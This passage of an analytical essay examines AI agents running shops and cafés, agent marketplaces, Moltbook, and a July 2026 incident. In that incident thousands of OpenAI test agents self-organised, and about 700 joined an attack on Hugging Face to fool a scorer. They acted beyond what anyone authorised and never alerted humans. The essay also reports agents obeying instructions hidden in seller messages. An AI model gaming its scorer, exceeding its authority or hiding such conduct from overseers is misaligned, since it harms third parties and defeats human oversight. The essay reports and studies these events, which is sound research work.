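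Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and let it set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that they ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, the problem copies have when they check one another's work. A third agent, which only designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful because its job was clearly separate.

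The results also improved partly because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Those who kept trying still found weaknesses. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got their own machine, they talked it into giving away its whole stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

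By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than the agent did. But *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes an agent that Andon Labs set up to buy conference supplies. When dozens of requests arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said that such agents handle a single task well but get overwhelmed by a hundred at once, which is roughly what a busy shop has to handle.

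### A shop with rent to pay

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the products, advertised for staff and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. After five months, a little over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken about $20,000 in sales, and the AI alone had cost about the same.

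Those figures probably understate the loss. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If all the sales money went back into the budget, Luna's account paid out about $60,000. Rent and AI costs would use $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for stock, fittings and the wages of two full-time employees, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs separately.

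Sales didn't cover the rent, so the shop would have lost money even if the AI had been free. This was partly because of what Luna sold and how. It charged $48 for a history book with a regular price of $25. A visiting reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found a jumble of novelty gifts and no other customers on a sunny afternoon. To buy a can of soda, he had to order it from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was at the counter. The clerk told another magazine that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

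Luna was also slow to deal with a problem employee. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

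The trial had no comparison shop with a human manager, so we can't tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Many new shops fail, and few sell enough novelty gifts to pay $7,500 a month. The trial is better evidence of how much help an agent still needs than of how it compares with a typical shopkeeper.

### The café that stopped selling food

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, where an agent called Mona was in charge and people made the coffee. Mona arranged the electricity, internet and outdoor seating permits and opened accounts with wholesalers. It first ran on Google's Gemini. In about four weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, much of it on one-off setup costs, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff,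 and canned tomatoes that no dish used. An Andon Labs employee thought that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its working memory. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) recounts that Mona also warned a barista about an event for 150 people that nobody had planned.

Seven months after opening, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). By then Mona was running on a newer model from OpenAI. It had stopped ordering fresh food altogether because some pastries went unsold in the summer and had to be thrown away. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) quotes a barista who saw groups come in at lunchtime, find nothing to eat but wrapped chocolate balls, and leave.

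Suppose a café throws away $30 of pastries a day but earns $100 on the ones it sells, plus $80 on the coffee that people buy with them. Ending the waste by dropping pastries saves $30 and loses $180. Branwen described this danger when managers steer by an internal measure. Cutting waste also cuts the revenue that should serve as the outside check. A human owner behind the counter would probably notice within a week.

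### When agents do the shopping

A network of agents outside any company would have to trade, so how well agents buy also matters. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. A customer's agent looking for a restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating, for example, would search a directory, message restaurants, compare their offers and pay for one. The researchers had set what each customer wanted and would pay, so they could compare each purchase with the best one available.

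The strongest models came close to the best result when the search returned suitable businesses. They did worse when they had more options, and often contacted only a few of them. All the models tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so answering quickly could be worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering something better. Some models also sent their money to dishonest businesses because they believed invented awards or followed instructions hidden in a seller's message.

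These models were from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. But a market where buyers take the first offer rewards sellers for speed, so sellers have little reason to improve their products. The market's operator could fix this by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them together. The operator would need the authority to make rules and remove cheats, and somebody would have to pay for this.

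### Thirty thousand agents inside one company

Agents have done much better inside software companies. In July 2026, AI translated the program Bun into another programming language, covering 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Translation suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. The work also splits into many files, and running the same tests on both versions catches many mistakes without anyone having to judge whether customers will like the result.

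In September 2026, roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's internal platform. If all of them had worked around the clock, they would have put in 720,000 hours a day, as much as 90,000 people working eight hours each. But some would have been waiting for a test to finish or a person to reply, so the count doesn't measure useful work. The agents also may not have been following one plan, since many small groups, each doing a different job for a different employee, would give the same total.

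Still, these numbers far exceed the teams of up to 100 agents that struggled in *Silo-Bench*, so a company can keep very many agents busy if it gives them separate jobs. Anthropic also supplied what the jobs needed, including its existing code, permission to change it, tests, computing power and employees who could decide what to keep.

### More code, fewer extra products

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers with AI were therefore producing up to about twice as much code for each release.

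A bottleneck could explain the gap. Suppose writing code takes a fraction *p* of the work needed for a release, and AI makes it *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* = 2.8, a factor of 1.3 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.36. Even if coding then became instant, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. That work includes deciding what to build, reviewing code, fixing faults that appear only when parts are combined, and getting approval.

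The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI may instead write longer programs for the same purpose, or people may use it to make small tools they never release. Releases can also become bigger and better without becoming more frequent. But if downloads haven't kept up either, many of the extra releases may be products that few people wanted, and more programming wouldn't fix that.

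Evidence on profit supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and competition may have forced companies to pass some of the gains on to customers. Companies also have to pay for new tools before earning anything from them.

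Such bottlenecks limit how much a company gains from adding agents. They would limit a network outside any company at least as much, since the people who approve a release or a budget, or know what a customer needs, mostly work for companies. Agents could remove a bottleneck by learning to do that part of the work too. If they learned to review code as reliably as they write it, the 56% limit in the example would rise for both companies and networks.

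### What Luna got from its owner

Sherwood News interviewed Luna, which described itself as owning and operating Andon Market. Legally it owned nothing. The shop belongs to a company called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff. Most of what Luna needed came from a firm, and a network without one would have to find substitutes:

| What a business needs | How Luna got it | What a network could try |
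|---|---|---|
| Starting money | Andon Labs provided $100,000 | Donations, cryptocurrency or its own earnings |
| Computing | Andon Labs paid Anthropic | Renting it from a provider that accepts the network as a customer |
| Premises | Andon Labs signed a three-year lease | Paying a person or company to sign |
| Staff | Andon Labs employed them | Hiring freelancers online |
| Private data | Andon Labs gave access to accounts, email and cameras | Buying data, or collecting it from customers who agree |
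| Someone to answer for harm | Andon Labs and its subsidiary | Leaving a deposit, or insurance if an insurer will sell it |

Almost every substitute involves another firm, which can charge for the service or refuse to provide it. In Coase's terms, the network would buy on the market what a company already has internally. That could be cheaper for some services, such as a few hours of freelance work, but it leaves the network dependent on its suppliers.

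**Computing costs.** An agent that has to pay for itself needs its sales to cover its computing as well as the goods it sells. If it sells $100 of goods a day that cost it $60, it has $40 left for rent, wages and computing, so it can't survive if computing alone costs $100. In Stockholm, computing cost at least as much as sales on many days. Falling token prices will help an agent's competitors as much as they help the agent.

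New businesses often lose money for years, and companies can persuade investors to cover the losses. For example, *Can AI labs ever turn a profit?* (Klement, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in 2025 to $4.6 billion, but that it spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $8.06 billion. The company reported its first operating profit in the quarter that ended in June 2026, though it made a net loss of $80.8 billion over the half-year (*Anthropic IPO proves profitable gen-AI is hard*, Mint, 2026). Investors put up with early losses because their shares give them a legal claim on later profits. A network with no legal form can't sell shares. It could sell digital tokens, but buyers would have little recourse if the agents kept the money.

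Agents could learn a lot from public information, but many valuable records are private. Before sharing its records, a hospital or bank would want to know who was responsible for keeping them safe. It would also want evidence that the supplier does good work and will still exist next year. A network could build a track record of completed jobs, which may be enough to win cheap work that the customer can check, such as converting a file to another format. A contract to run a company's payroll would be harder to win, because the customer may not discover a mistake until employees complain.

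**Physical assets and liability.** Software can't serve coffee or hold a building permit in its own name. Agents can pay people to do physical work, but someone has to obey labour law, and Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow it, according to etailment. A researcher at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer of the AI-run café got food poisoning. The business behind the café would be the obvious one to sue. If there were no person or company behind it, the customer might have nobody to sue, and many customers would go elsewhere if they knew that.

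### Could a company belong to nobody?

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software could get most of these legal abilities without any change in the law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which says that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
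3. The company receives money or other property.
4. The person leaves, and the company carries on with no members.

The company would be the legal person, not the software. It could own property, sign contracts and sue, and the software would make its decisions. Some state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set time, such as 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. Another suggestion is for two companies to own each other, so that each always has a member.

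Other lawyers disagreed about whether this would work or was desirable. Lynn LoPucki broadly accepted in 2018 that such companies were possible and feared that criminals would use them, because nobody could arrest or deter the controller. He also doubted that states would close the loophole, since they compete for registration fees. Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would reject his interpretation. A judge could well conclude that the rules allowing a company to exist briefly without members are meant for emergencies, such as the death of a sole owner, and not to let a company operate without owners forever.

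No court seems to have settled the question. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, but Bayern's method makes the company the legal person, so the effect of those laws on it is unclear. Contracts are a smaller obstacle, because American law already allows software to make binding agreements on behalf of whoever uses it. Other countries also hold whoever uses the software responsible for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

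People who run an agent network without registering a company may still be legally liable for it. Courts can treat people who run a business together as partners even if they never meant to form a partnership, and partners are personally liable for the business's debts. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on that basis against large investors in a blockchain organisation that said it wasn't a legal entity. People who fund or profit from an agent network could face similar claims.

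Even a valid ownerless company would have practical trouble, because American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it, and a landlord or supplier may want a personal guarantee. Agents could avoid most of these problems with one willing human, who would legally own an ordinary company and do whatever the agents advised. This is much simpler than Bayern's route and hard to detect. The company would resemble version B in practice but would legally still be version A. The owner could change his mind, sell the company or empty its bank account, and a court could order him to stop.

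### When a newcomer would still win

Established firms can buy the same agents, and they already have customers, data, licences and money. Andon Labs has released Pion, a system that lets owners hand an existing organisation over to agents with access to email, phones and banking. So far it is available only as a research preview with a waiting list.

However, buying agents is easier than reorganising a company around them. The economic historian Paul David showed that factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was. The larger gains came decades later, when each machine had its own small motor and owners could lay out the factory to suit the work. A company that gives its programmers agents but keeps the same weekly approval meeting may be making a similar mistake. A newcomer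 can design its approvals, records and jobs for agents from the start.

An incumbent may also have a reason to wait. Suppose a translation agency makes $8 million a year by charging for translators' hours, and an automated service would replace that business and make $5 million a year. The agency would lose $3 million a year by switching, while a newcomer would gain $5 million. Once the newcomer starts taking customers, the agency can no longer count on the $8 million and has to switch too, but the newcomer has a head start.

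The value of that head start depends on how quickly customers switch suppliers. If an incumbent loses 8% of its customers each year until it catches up, it still has 78% of them after three years but only 43% after ten. Newcomers should therefore do best where customers can switch easily and incumbents take a long time to change, and worst where customers need years to trust a supplier or the business needs a licence, a factory or private records. Online translation and small software tools are closer to the first case, and hospitals and banks are closer to the second.

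Petersson's forecast, which Lichtenberg reports, follows a similar order. In June 2026 he thought that AI was ready to run a vending business, would be ready for something like Walmart in about two years, and would need about five for health care. He thinks the threat to established companies will come from "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them at all". His own shops don't yet support that view. Agents made most of the decisions, and the shops still lost money in a trade where a human manager could have used the same software to order stock and made the other decisions without it.

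A newcomer's lead would last longer if incumbents couldn't buy what it used. An AI developer could keep its best model for itself and enter other industries with it, for example by offering accounting services that no customer of its older models could match. This makes sense only if the new business earns more than selling access to the model would. Rival developers would also have to be well behind, or incumbents could buy a comparable model from them. The winner in that case would be a corporation with shareholders and a very large computing budget.

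## 2026: groups of agents that formed without a plan

Researchers designed the agent teams in the 2025 and 2026 tests, and Andon Labs gave each of its shop agents a job. A network of agents without a company would have to organise itself. In 2026, two very large groups of agents had a chance to do so: the members of a social network called Moltbook, and agents in an OpenAI test who were supposed to be working alone.

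### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, where people could only watch. Agents could start topics, post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. More than 150,000 registered within three days, and the homepage later gave a figure of over 2.8 million, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of the agents also worked elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers.

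Posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity soon made headlines. But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting on their own. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, with the same average, give about 1.4. Li took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human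 influence.

Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six most famous themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently part of one bot farm, wrote about 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day.

Timing is indirect evidence, because an owner can also schedule advertisements at regular intervals. Li checked the method against a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every agent needed a new login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which is consistent with attentive owners logging them back in. But Li also attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to agents that didn't need an owner to log them in, which contradicts that explanation. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that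 public records alone can't show how much people prompted the agents, so the 54.8% is only a rough estimate.

Much of the rest was imitation. Lin and colleagues, cited by Li, found that about a third of all messages duplicated viral templates and that over 93% of comments got no reply. In Li's own data, agents who received a comment on a post returned it about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced their communities' norms, but held little real dialogue. These habits can make a site look organised even if its members have no joint plan.

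The agents coordinated only weakly. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a preprint by Yee and Sharma in which agents succeeded at 6.7% of cooperative tasks, and calls this detectable but not robust. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) also found severe overhead when Moltbook agents tackled tasks without central direction. The studies variously count agents, messages and tasks, so their percentages can't be combined into a breakdown of the whole site. But they suggest that prompting and copying explain far more of what people saw than joint work does. The agents also had little reason to work together, since they had different owners and jobs.

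### The message board of July 2026

The agents in OpenAI's test had a much stronger reason to cooperate. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and intended each to work alone. Because of a mistake, an estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents were copies of the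 same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

This wasn't the first such group. OpenAI reports that in May its agents had already found unexpected ways to message one another. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes another case that began that month, in which agents doing web research made about 17,000 edits to a dormant programming wiki and shared answers to their tasks. Simon cautions that the two groups came from the same developer, so they aren't independent evidence that agents in general would do this.

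**Sharing the work.** About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes. The new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], saw that agents were duplicating one another's work and began to assign jobs. It became an important manager, though it sent only about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

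The agents also invented rules. They named an owner for each shared resource and posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering. When one shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step, got no vetoes and went ahead.

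Most of the agents said they wanted to pass the test. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, so those with impossible tasks looked for a general way to fool it. METR had an AI label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

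The agents were trying to fool a scoring check that OpenAI had never set up, and answers the group had worked out within hours would have passed. Simon concludes that a group can coordinate well while its beliefs are false and its actions go beyond what anyone authorised. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

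METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But by 13 July the group hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The researchers also relied on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that the AI may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

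### Where trust failed

Any agent could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted response. A different agent worried in its reasoning that someone might be impersonating agents on purpose. The agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the ordinary messages on the board. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

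A signature can't show whether its author is honest or right. Signing also came too late to test whether it would have helped at the group's full size, because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. By then, all 11 agents that METR identified as leading the attack had stopped. METR thinks something outside the group shut many of them down.

Some trust failures were ordinary clashes over shared work. One agent found that something had changed a file it had asked others to leave alone, and in its reasoning it blamed someone "reckless or malign". METR didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work, so there was little need on the board for the policing that suppresses cheats in a honeybee colony.

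### Helping the group or helping themselves

The incident may show that a working organisation can arise without anyone planning it. Within about a day, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had a manager, a division of labour, shared rules and a way to hand work to a successor. Simon calls the hierarchy "real but fragile". An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so the behaviour may have been partly a learned habit that appeared in the wrong situation.

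In *Help peer*, the blogger Sean Goedecke reads the same incident as evidence that agents don't cooperate by default. He quotes an agent that wrote "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit" and then reasoned that the group might find something useful if helping freed another agent's time. In his view, the agent helped because it expected a return, and didn't treat the other copy's task as its own. Goedecke dates the incident to May, when the earlier messaging happened, but OpenAI's and METR's reports put the attack in July.

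Goedecke draws a larger conclusion from this about races that hurt every competitor, which are common because whoever holds back loses to those who don't. He argues that AI could escape them only if one AI were dominant, or if all the copies of a model saw themselves as one being and couldn't imagine having separate goals. He thinks developers are on course for neither, because hardware favours running many copies at once and training makes each copy better at its own task. An outsider could also mislead copies that shared one identity by posing as another copy.

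METR's evidence only partly fits Goedecke's account. Some agents ran experiments that risked ending their own chances of success and could benefit only the others. Many of them had little to lose because they had little computing budget left or thought they had already failed. But one that still had a very large budget hesitated over losing its own chance, then went ahead after others urged it to. Another agent proposed an experiment of this kind but cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because the risk to its task seemed too high.

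Self-interest and loyalty also usually led to the same behaviour. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so an agent that cared only about its own score had good reason to contribute. Cases where the two motives conflicted are more informative, and the agents behaved inconsistently in them. This inconsistency counts against Wei Dai's assumption that copies all have the same aims, but it also means Goedecke's single quotation isn't typical of every agent.

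### When a group counts as one agent

Even if the copies pursued partly separate aims, the group may still have been acting as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on what the members think. Under this definition, a group is a collective agent if treating it as one rational decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after something changes.

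The definition compares a detailed model of all the members with a simple model of the group. Let *V* be what the members do and τ(*V*) a summary of it, such as a country's total pollution. Let *y* be a change to the members and ω(*y*) the matching change in the simple model. If *V*\* is what the simple model predicts, then the two models must agree about the probability of each outcome:

P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after ω(*y*)).

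This must hold for every change under study and when nothing changes. In the simple model, the group must then choose whatever best serves some goal in each situation. Its behaviour must also differ between at least two situations, because otherwise a rock would count as an agent whose goal is to stay where it is.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens who vote on how much their own country should pollute:

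1. Each citizen gains something from domestic pollution but suffers from the world total.
2. The researchers change some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate how the countries' votes come out.
3. They then replace the citizens with five imaginary players, one for each country. A player's goal is to maximise *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², where *q* is its own pollution and *Q* is the world total.
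4. They use the five players to predict the new pollution levels and compare these with the results of the votes.

Suppose there are only two countries, each with *A* = 12, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1. The best choice for each is *q* = 6 − *Q*, so both pollute 2 units. If a tax lowers *A* to 9 in one country, that country cuts its pollution to 1 unit and the other raises its own to 2.5. If real votes followed this pattern after every such change, each country would behave like one person with one goal.

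The prediction's accuracy in the simulation depended on the voting rule. When the median vote decided, the five-player model's error was 89% smaller than the error from assuming that nothing would change. It was 95% smaller under a rule that charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, but 9% larger when one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The same citizens can therefore form something close to a single agent or nothing like one, depending on the voting rule.

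The definition doesn't require members to talk to one another or to want the same thing, so the lack of dialogue on Moltbook doesn't rule the site out. But someone would have to find a goal that predicts how the whole site reacts to a change, such as a new way of ranking posts. The shutdown suggests this would be hard. Posts against humanity fell to about a seventh of their earlier share afterwards, but the behaviour of human owners could explain that even if the site had no goal. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, members whose rules for acting never adapt to changed circumstances can't form a collective agent in any meaningful sense. An agent that posts from the same template whatever the effect comes close to being such a member.

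A more plausible goal for the July group was to find a general way to get past the scorer. That would help explain why participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the board's agents to over 90% once the attack looked promising. But the definition requires more than an explanation that fits one series of events. Researchers would have to repeat the test with changes, such as telling the agents the truth about the scorer or removing the main manager. If the group acted as one agent, it should drop the project in the first case and replace the manager in the second. This prediction would be wrong about the agents that delayed or cancelled risky experiments, so the group might count as a single agent for some decisions and not for others.

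### From forming a group to running a business

The July incident shows that agents can form a large group quickly if they have a shared problem, a place to leave messages and similar training. Moltbook had far more agents and a ready-made place to talk, but no shared problem, and little joint work followed. The July incident modestly supports version B of the claim, the network with no company around it, because it means that a network doesn't necessarily need a human to assign the first jobs.

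Running a business is harder, partly because the agents have to divide the rewards. An agent that learns how to fool a scorer can tell a thousand others and still use the trick itself, but if it keeps the $100 a customer pays, the others get nothing. The board's agents seldom traded with one another, and they never had to agree on wages or decide who should bear a loss, which are the disputes where partly separate aims would matter most.

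The group also didn't pay for its computing. The agents ran for days at OpenAI's expense, and METR used about $400,000 of AI credits just to analyse what had happened. A business that spent days on a requirement that didn't exist would have to cover the cost from sales. The agents had no customers who could have shown them their mistake by refusing to buy.

Above all, a business has to survive the loss of its members. Activity on the board dropped sharply when many of its agents stopped on 12 July, and the group couldn't start new ones itself. The group's records lasted longer, and another set of agents later found the board and began using the same signatures. A group's methods can therefore outlive the agents that invented them, although in this case OpenAI had launched both sets of agents.

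## 2023 to 2026: which parts of the biological analogy carry over to AI

The group of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 couldn't replace the agents it lost, as a body replaces its dead cells. People who compare AI collectives to bodies usually have later systems in mind. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave one of the fullest versions of the comparison in a talk at a workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025.

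### From empires to merged minds

Millidge thinks that principal-agent problems, along with poor information, are the main limit on how large a state can grow. His example is ancient Egypt, which never became a world government even though each conquest could supply more troops for the next. A pharaoh couldn't be everywhere, so he had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself, and officials, who might keep the taxes.

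An AI in the pharaoh's position could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge expects AIs to pass their internal states to one another directly instead of putting everything into words. They could also remember past behaviour for longer, read one another's thoughts to detect lies, and even merge. He suggests that coordination costs might then disappear and that minds would grow into much larger "super-minds", as single cells once joined to form animals.

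The part about copies is close to Wei Dai's 2019 argument and supports version A of the claim, in which people own the company and agents staff it. The part about merging belongs to version C, in which the collective becomes one mind. It needs more support, because a company's agents could coordinate very easily while remaining thousands of separate programs with separate jobs.

The biology also happened in a different order. Millidge's AIs form large groups because they can coordinate easily, but the first multicellular groups probably didn't communicate better than single cells. Snowflake yeast formed clusters simply because daughter cells failed to separate. Cells are therefore a poor precedent for the idea that better communication produces larger groups.

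Tests also have not shown that copying agents removes coordination problems. In *Silo-Bench*, teams of copies with a shared goal exchanged plenty of information but failed to combine it. But these copies communicated in text, so the test does not show what they could achieve by transferring internal states directly.

Millidge calls much of this speculative and raises several doubts. AIs might merge for one project and separate afterwards, much as slime moulds gather to reproduce and then disperse. A super-mind could also develop "mind cancer" if some of its members started copying themselves at the expense of the rest. He thinks alignment, the work of making AIs pursue the intended goals, would protect the super-mind against this.

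Distance also limits how fast a mind can think, because a thought that involves all its parts can't take less time than light takes to cross it. This hardly matters for competition with companies, since light crosses a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, and agents usually take much longer than that to write a reply. It would matter more for a much larger mind. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit and more than four years to reach the nearest star system, so a mind spread between stars would have to send out successors and trust them not to change.

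### Why identical weights aren't relatedness

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how similar two individuals are compared with the rest of the population, so it depends partly on which individuals interact. Copies of a model run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, but this alone is not enough to give them the relatedness of 1 that clones have.

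Suppose half the agents in a market run model A, which helps its partners, and the other half run model B, which doesn't. Relatedness is then

*r* = P(partner runs A, if you run A) − P(partner runs A, if you run B).

If agents meet at random, agents running A and agents running B each have a partner running A 50% of the time, and *r* is 0. If agents running A have a partner running A 80% of the time, and agents running B do 20% of the time, *r* is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if agents always meet their own kind. Any two copies of A have identical weights in all three cases. If every agent ran A, *r* would be undefined, because there would be no differences between agents to measure.

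The costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule don't fit either, because they are measured in offspring and an agent has none. When an agent finishes its job, its owner can stop the program, and people decide how many copies to start next. Helping another agent could increase the number of copies only indirectly, for example if customers noticed that a model worked well in teams and rented more of it. Even then, price and marketing might matter more than helpfulness.

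Training can directly encourage or discourage cooperation between copies of an AI model. Suppose an agent loses 2 points by helping a teammate, who gains 3. Training discourages helping if the developer credits each action only with the acting agent's points, but encourages it if the developer credits the action with the team's total, which rises by 1. The copies have identical weights in both cases, so whether they learn to help depends on the scoring rule, much as helping among cells depends on relatedness.

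Instructions can also give copies of the same model conflicting goals. For example, a bakery's agent and a mill's agent may run the same model while one tries to buy flour at the lowest price and the other tries to sell it at the highest. In July 2026, agents that were nearly all copies of one model still differed over whether to risk their own tasks for the group.

The closest counterpart to relatedness is therefore the overlap between agents' goals. Copies of today's models share a goal only if somebody gives it to them. A company can write one goal into every agent's instructions, although the agents may interpret it differently. In a network with no owner, running the same model doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate.

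### Shared fate and a common start

An animal's cells pass on their genes only if the animal reproduces, and according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, selection no longer acts on such parts individually. The AI equivalent would be a model that people kept copying only if the group it worked in succeeded. Today's models don't depend on a group in this way. For example, if Andon Labs' gift shop closes, the model behind its manager, Luna, will still be available for other jobs, and people can use it without any other agents.

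Shared fate matters less for today's AI agents than for cells. Cells need it because each could otherwise gain by reproducing in ways that harm the body. Today's agents mostly can't reproduce, so they have little of this conflict. That could change if agents controlled money and servers and could start copies of themselves. Those that used the group's resources to copy themselves would become more common, and "mind cancer" would be a fairly literal description. For now, conflicting instructions, training on individual scores and ordinary mistakes are greater risks to a collective. Shared fate might reduce the first two problems, but it wouldn't reduce ordinary mistakes.

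A body's cells all descend from one egg. AI copies have an even stricter common origin, because they all start from one saved file and their owner can restart them from it every day.

For example, if a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 0.01% chance per day of picking up a harmful habit that it then keeps, about 10 agents will have the habit after 100 days without a restart. If the company restarts them all each morning, it can expect 0.1 affected agents on a typical day. But restarting also erases anything useful the agents have learned about customers.

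Companies can avoid that loss by letting agents keep notes, but notes can carry bad habits across a restart, much as the July message board passed methods on to later agents. Agents that kept learning after release, each from its own work, would also drift further apart, as a body's cells do when they accumulate mutations with age. Starting from the same saved file would then protect the group less. It gives no protection against a flaw in that file, because every copy has the flaw from the beginning.

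### Specialists and police

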